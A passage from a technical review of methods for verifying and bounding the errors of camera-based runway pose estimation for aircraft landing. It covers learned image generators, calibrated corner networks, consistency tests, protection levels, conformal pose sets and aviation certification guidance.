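Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but tie each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting. During training, the generator receives the value that the simulator used to render each image. The state determines the shapes in the scene, and the latent variables rescale and shift the brightness of the layers that the network builds the image from. For example, if a latent variable can change a value of 0.6 by up to 20 per cent, the result lies between 0.48 and 0.72. The proof then covers a range of conditions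 that an engineer can describe.

The verifier lets these conditions change at every step, so it allows for light that flickers twenty times a second. This is safe but makes the reachable sets larger than necessary.

On the taxiing images, a generator of this kind with 50,000 parameters had a smaller error than the original GAN with 2.76 million (0.037 against 0.041). The difference was larger for colour images of the braking scene, where the new generator scored 0.823 for structural similarity and the GAN 0.489 (identical images score 1). Akinwande and colleagues have so far settled 82 per cent of the cells in the colour version, after replacing the network that estimates the distance with a simpler one.

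These scores do not enter the guarantee either. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the camera it replaces.

### Appearance against geometry

The main argument for learned generators is that they capture texture, lighting and wear, but the taxiing experiments give it little support. Katz and colleagues adjusted every image to the same average brightness and left other weather and times of day to future work. Their latent variables mainly represent the position of the centreline dashes, which polygons could also describe. The braking scenes provide better evidence because they vary in lighting and weather, although the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. None of these experiments tests worn markings separately.

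Learned generators also make geometric errors that the pinhole equations would avoid. The worst match that Katz and colleagues found for their chosen generator was near the limit of the tested range. In that image, the runway's edge line, which indicates how close the aircraft is to leaving the runway, is at a slightly wrong angle. Akinwande and colleagues found that the GANs reproduce the average brightness of the braking scenes but lose their structure.

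More state variables would make these errors harder to rule out. The 10,000 taxiing images sample two variables at about 100 values each. Sampling the six variables of a full pose as densely would take a trillion images. A geometric generator needs no additional images, because the same equations apply to every pose. Verification would be difficult with either generator, since dividing each of the six dimensions into 128 parts gives about 4.4 trillion cells.

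### The geometric model's link to the camera

The objection about generated images also applies to geometry, because no real camera records exactly the polygons that a geometric model draws. In the work of Santa Cruz and colleagues and of Ladner and colleagues, the thresholding step and the noise budget must account for the difference. Wear and lighting therefore still matter, since a worn stripe may fall below the threshold and disappear, and a bright reflection may add pixels.

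The permitted difference can even be larger than a learned generator's measured error. Ladner and colleagues allow 1 per cent of the pixels in the sign images to be wrong, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.1. The taxiing GAN's error is 0.041, though the images are too different for a close comparison. The geometric guarantee still holds for an image with 1 per cent of its pixels wrong, as long as the target's edges are intact, whereas the taxiing guarantee does not cover an image that differs from every generated one.

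The noise budget is an explicit condition of the theorem, which covers any image within that budget, however rare. An empty set of poses can reveal in flight that an image has exceeded the budget. Geng and colleagues' bound is also part of the guarantee, but it holds for a proportion of runs and cannot be used to identify the others.

The evidence that real images meet the noise budget is nevertheless statistical, and Ladner and colleagues' test with the sign supplies only 138 images. The work on learned generators uses far more images, but all of them come from simulators. Even the "real" images in the comparisons by Katz, Cai, Geng and Akinwande are simulated, so the measured gaps exclude any difference between the simulator and a physical camera. Training on real photographs would remove this limitation, but it would require measuring the vehicle's state for each photograph.

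Other parts of the geometric link, the camera's calibration and the target's dimensions, are measured directly, and the values apply to every pose. The weights of a learned generator have no physical meaning, so a good match in one state is weak evidence of a good match in another. The threshold and the noise budget are more like the learned generator in this respect, because the number of wrong pixels in fog can only be determined from recordings made in fog.

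## Learned runway pose estimation with calibrated uncertainty

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues use a neural network to find the four corners of the runway in a colour image and predict how uncertain each position is. A solver then computes the pose from the corners and the runway's known dimensions, and a test borrowed from satellite navigation rejects corners that do not fit the runway's shape.

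### Finding the corners

The network receives a crop of 224 by 224 pixels from an image of about 3,000 by 2,000. To make the crops, Valentin and colleagues first halve the image's resolution as many times as needed for the runway to fit, then draw random squares until one contains the whole runway. This requires knowing where the runway is, so their results assume a perfect runway detector in front of the network.

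The network then works in four steps.

1. A standard image network turns the crop into a coarse grid of features, and one more layer turns these into a heat map for each corner.
2. The softmax function rescales each heat map so that its values are positive and sum to 1.
3. The estimated corner is the average of all grid positions, weighted by these values. If two neighbouring cells have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the corner lies a quarter of the way from the first to the second, so the result can be much finer than the grid.
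4. A separate output gives a standard deviation for each coordinate.

For a coordinate with error e and predicted standard deviation σ, the usual training penalty is e²/(2σ²) + ln σ. The first term penalises a small σ when the error is large, and the second penalises a large σ. On average, the penalty is lowest when σ matches the typical error. The formula printed in Valentin and colleagues' paper counts the second term twice. Training with that formula would make the predicted standard deviations too small, and they would need to be increased by 41 per cent to correct them. Valentin and colleagues found that theirs needed an increase of about 20 per cent, so the doubled term may be in the code too.

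Apart from this slight overconfidence, the predictions were well calibrated, meaning that errors of a given size occurred about as often as predicted. The mean error was between 0.50 and 0.80 pixels for three image networks, compared with 1.46 to 10.59 pixels when a conventional output layer replaced the weighted average. The networks process 30 to 60 images per second on a consumer laptop. Valentin and colleagues do not report the resulting pose error in metres.

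The experiment used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from the first LARD data set, split at random. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) avoid a random split in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* because images of the same runway are too similar. The 7,868 LARD training images they kept show only 27 runways, about 290 images each. A random split almost certainly puts the same runways in both the training and validation sets, so Valentin and colleagues' results do not show how accurate the network is at a new airport.

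### Testing whether the corners fit

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) lets a satellite navigation receiver use signals from more satellites than it needs to check whether its measurements are consistent with one position. A runway's four corners provide similar redundancy, because they give eight image coordinates and a pose has only six unknowns.

As a smaller example of the test, suppose an aircraft's height and orientation are known, but its distance and sideways position are not. Four points lie across the start of the runway, 6 m and 18 m to either side of the centreline. The aircraft is 1,000 m away and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so 1 m covers one pixel and the points should appear at −18, −6, 6 and 18. The network predicts a standard deviation of 1 pixel for each point. It places the first three correctly but the last at 24.

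1. Fit the pose. A point X metres from the centreline appears at a pixel position that is a straight-line function of X, with a slope of 1,000 divided by the distance. The best line through the four points is 1.5 + 1.15X, which gives a distance of 870 m instead of 1,000 m.
2. Project the known points using this pose. They should appear at −19.2, −5.4, 8.4 and 22.2.
3. Subtract these values from the network's. The differences, called residuals, are 1.2, −0.6, −2.4 and 1.8. Divide each by its standard deviation, square it and add up the results, which gives 10.8.
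4. Compare the sum with a threshold. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with the predicted standard deviations, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (four measurements minus two unknowns). It then exceeds 9.2 only once in 100 images, so a test with this false-alarm rate rejects the points.

The full problem also has two degrees of freedom, eight minus six. For correct corners, the sums in the experiment closely followed the theoretical distribution. To simulate a fault, Valentin and colleagues moved the known positions by 184 m, as if the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The faulty sums were clearly separate from the normal ones. This suggests that the sums can reveal one type of large error, but the paper gives no detection rate.

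The final decision in the printed algorithm is reversed. The algorithm computes the chi-squared density, which is high when the corners fit well, and rejects the corners if the density exceeds the threshold. The paper's text describes the correct rule.

The test cannot detect errors that are consistent with a different pose. If the network in the example placed the points at −20.7, −6.9, 6.9 and 20.7, every residual would be zero and the distance would again be 870 m. In the full problem, shifting all four corners together looks much like a small turn of the camera. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated. A parallel runway of the same size would also pass the test, and could mislead the 2023 runway filter as well. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a landing pipeline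 that selects the runway detected with the highest confidence, which may not be the right one.

Four corners are also too few to identify which one is faulty. Any three normally fit some pose exactly, so the system has to discard the whole image.

### Bounding the effect of undetected faults

With a lower false-alarm rate, larger faults go undetected. At one false alarm in 100,000 images, the threshold in the example rises from 9.2 to 23.0, so the test misses the misplaced point and its distance error of 130 m.

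*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik et al., 2026) calculates how large such errors can be. A protection level is a bound on the pose error that holds with a chosen probability even if the test has missed a fault. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, which is the largest error that is safe for the operation, the aircraft has to rely on other instruments.

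For each corner, the algorithm finds the direction of error that changes the pose most while leaving the smallest residual. It then computes how large a fault in that direction can be before the test is likely enough to detect it. The protection level is the resulting pose error for the worst corner, plus a margin for ordinary noise. With the paper's risk settings, the example has a protection level of about 490 m, with 320 m from the possible fault and 170 m from noise.

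The simulated runway in the paper is 50 m wide and 3 km long, and the error in each corner coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 pixel. From 1 km away, the protection level along the runway exceeds 400 m with four corners. It falls to about 32 m with 20 points and to less than 26 m with 30. Extra markings with known positions can therefore greatly reduce the protection level, but the calculation assumes that their errors are independent, and a network may well misplace neighbouring points in the same direction.

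Knowing the aircraft's orientation from another sensor also reduces the protection levels. At 2 km, with four corners, the level along the runway falls from more than 700 m to less than 140 m. The sideways and vertical levels fall from between 24 and 52 m to about 2.5 and 6 m. For comparison, the edge of the runway is 25 m from its centreline.

The largest of these bounds are doubtful because the method treats the camera equations as linear near the estimated pose. In the example, the protection level allows the scale of the image to be wrong by 49 per cent. If the estimated distance is 1,000 m, the linear approximation gives an error of up to 490 m in either direction, but the true distance could be from about 670 to 1,950 m. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* reports a related problem with Airbus's landing data, where the predicted uncertainties were well calibrated in the image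 but less so after conversion to aircraft positions. It attributes this to the linear approximation at long range and small errors in the camera's calibration.

The bounds also assume a fault probability of one in 10,000 per corner, which Beyer Bruvik and colleagues have not measured, and errors that remain Gaussian out to about 4.6 standard deviations. Valentin and colleagues have far too few validation images to check such rare errors. Testing the bounds over whole approaches requires continuous recordings with exact positions. *PASS* (2026) provides a simulator for this purpose because existing resources do not connect runway perception with this kind of evaluation.

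### Conformal pose sets

*Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang and Pavone, 2023) avoids the Gaussian assumption by applying conformal prediction to keypoints, which are points with known positions on the object.

1. For each labelled calibration image, multiply the error of every keypoint by the network's confidence in it, and keep the largest product as the image's score. The score is high when the network is confidently wrong.
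2. Sort the scores. With 200 calibration images and a chosen probability of 90 per cent, the threshold is the 181st smallest score.
3. In a new image, draw a disc around each keypoint with a radius equal to the threshold divided by the network's confidence. The pose set contains every pose that places all keypoints inside their discs.

If the threshold is 2 pixels, a keypoint with a confidence of 0.5 gets a disc with a radius of 4 pixels, and one with a confidence of 0.1 gets a radius of 20. Because each score comes from the worst keypoint in the image, the probability that all true keypoints lie inside their discs is at least 90 per cent, and when they do, the true pose is in the set. If each keypoint had its own 90 per cent guarantee instead, four independent guarantees would all hold only 66 per cent of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) reports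 that its pose sets contained the truth 30 to 45 per cent less often than its keypoint sets did.

Yang and Pavone compute a pose set similar to that of Ladner and colleagues, but they derive the region for each point from past errors instead of from the lit pixels and a noise assumption.

Yang and Pavone tested the method on eight household objects on a table. For target probabilities of 90 and 60 per cent, the share of sets that contained the true pose was generally within five percentage points of the target. This test slightly favours the method because the 200 calibration images were among the 1,214 test images. Computing the largest possible error within a set took about eight seconds, and for some images the rotation bound was 180°, which rules out no rotations.

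*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a detector's bounding box around the runway. This helps ensure that the crop contains the whole runway, but it does not bound the aircraft's pose.

Yang and Pavone point out that the guarantee usually fails if the calibration images come from a single video, because its frames are not independent. A designer would therefore need images from many separate landings.

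### When the images change

The clearest measurement of how conformal pose sets perform under changed conditions comes from work on spacecraft. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) calibrated the method on computer-generated images and tested it on photographs of a model spacecraft, some in diffuse lighting and others in strong direct light. The table gives the share of images whose set contained the true pose, and the share of silent failures, in which the set contained some poses but not the true one.

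| Chosen probability | True pose in set, diffuse light | True pose in set, direct light | Silent failures, diffuse light | Silent failures, direct light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% | 8.0% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 10.6% | 41.3% | 40.9% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% | 43.5% | 26.0% |

In the remaining images the set was empty, which the system can at least treat as a warning. At a chosen probability of 95 per cent, the sets contained the true pose in about 97 per cent of the images under both kinds of lighting. A successful test at one probability is therefore weak evidence that the sets will contain the true pose as often as they should at another.

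Chenni and colleagues then used a network to make the calibration images look like the photographs without changing their geometry, so the pose labels stayed correct. At the 90 per cent level, the sets now contained the true pose in more than 92 per cent of the images, and silent failures fell to about 3 per cent. But the sets became much larger. In two example images, the median radius of the discs grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. The test also favoured the method, because the network had learned the new appearance from the test photographs, although without their pose labels.

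Runway data sets provide evidence mainly about the detector. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same approaches with five image sources and kept the training airports separate from the test airports. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane worked well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best overall result. All the images show clear weather, and none came from a camera on an aircraft.

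Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on unaltered and altered images of 79 unfamiliar runways. A box counted as correct only if it overlapped the true one by at least 70 per cent. The detector made an error on 20 per cent of the unaltered images. At the highest level of each alteration, the error rate was 29 per cent for fog, 61 per cent for brightness, 62 per cent for defocus and 82 per cent for noise. The fog was added artificially to clear images, so real fog could cause more errors.

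They also tested three monitors. One checks whether the aircraft is in the intended approach region, another compares simple image properties such as brightness with those of the training images, and a third checks for unusual activity inside the network. On the unaltered images, the three together reduced undetected errors from 20 to about 10 per cent of all images, but also rejected correct results on another 31 per cent. In the heaviest fog, the image-property monitor missed errors on only about 1 per cent of images, but it rejected 95 per cent of all images, most of which the detector had handled correctly.

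*From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* includes a foggy landing at Charlotte. The network failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainty did not consistently increase in those frames. When the uncertainty stays low, a navigation filter would give the wrong position too much weight. The consistency test can catch some of these failures, but not when the misplaced corners fit another pose.

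The known geometry can also be out of date. Bougacha and colleagues found that an open database of runway corners was usually wrong by a few metres, and sometimes by more after maintenance or repainting. If all four recorded corners are shifted 5 m in the same direction, they still fit the image perfectly, but the computed aircraft position is wrong by 5 m. This error affects the learned and the certified geometric systems equally.

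### Comparison with the certified geometric systems

The table compares the learned pipeline with the two geometric systems that estimate a full pose, using their runway experiments.

| | Valentin and colleagues | Santa Cruz and colleagues | Ladner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Colour, rendered from satellite pictures | Binary, drawn by the generator | Binary, simulated |
| Distance | Mostly 150 m to 5.6 km | 1.2 to 4 m, miniature markings | 50 to 350 m |
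| Accuracy | 0.5 to 0.8 pixels per corner | Median position error of 128 mm | Set covers 0.16 to 0.64% of the pose volume |
| Time per image | 17 to 33 ms for the corner network | About 4 ms for the estimator alone | 2.1 to 2.8 s |
| Assurance | Calibrated uncertainty and a fault test | Error bound, unproven between grid poses | Set contains the true pose if the noise assumptions hold |

These figures cannot be ranked directly because the accuracies are in pixels, millimetres and shares of a six-dimensional volume, for different cameras and targets. The corner network's time excludes the detector and the pose calculation, while the estimator's time excludes the search for a matching image. The geometric systems were not tested on unfamiliar airports or changes in lighting, since their runway images contained only the target. A fair comparison would test all three on the same recorded landings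 and report errors in runway coordinates.

The learned pipeline has an advantage in range. In a LARD 2.0 image taken from 6,000 m, a painted stripe 1.8 m wide covers only 0.3 pixels. A system that needs the outlines of individual stripes cannot work at that distance with that camera, although a geometric model of the whole runway might. The learned network also accepts ordinary colour images, whereas both geometric systems need a separate step to produce a clean binary image.

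In return, the guarantee of Ladner and colleagues holds for each individual image that meets its assumptions.

### What the aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. According to Dario and colleagues, developers following this guidance should define the conditions in which the learned component is meant to work, including environment, location and time of day. The training data should represent these conditions, and the system should monitor for inputs unlike the training data. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and acceptable ways to comply with them.

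The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in July 2024. The roadmap distinguishes systems that are fixed after training from systems that continue to learn in service, and the FAA plans to draw on industry standards. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE address the development process in a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* discussed certification in July 2026, and the documents it cited from the two aviation authorities were still guidance, a proposal and a roadmap, not binding rules.

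The learned pipeline partly matches this approach because it quantifies its uncertainty, monitors its own output, and uses a network that stays fixed after training. But Valentin and colleagues state that full compliance would require thoroughly validating the calibration and the fault test across many operating conditions.

Protection levels fit aviation practice best because authorities already require them for satellite navigation, but the small failure probabilities involved are hard to prove. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a corner fails less than once in 10,000 images, a developer would need about 30,000 independent images without a failure. A conformal set with a failure probability of one in 100,000, the risk level in the simulation by Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, would need at least 99,999 calibration images.

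The set-based method of Ladner and colleagues contains no trained component, so the requirements for training data do not apply, and developers could use the established rules for aircraft software. Its proof is not yet a complete safety case. The developer would have to express the noise budget in terms of the conditions that specify an operating domain, such as visibility and rain. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues also note that certified bounds of this kind do not allocate risk among possible faults or connect the result to an alert limit. Supplying the missing figures would again require recordings from many independent landings.
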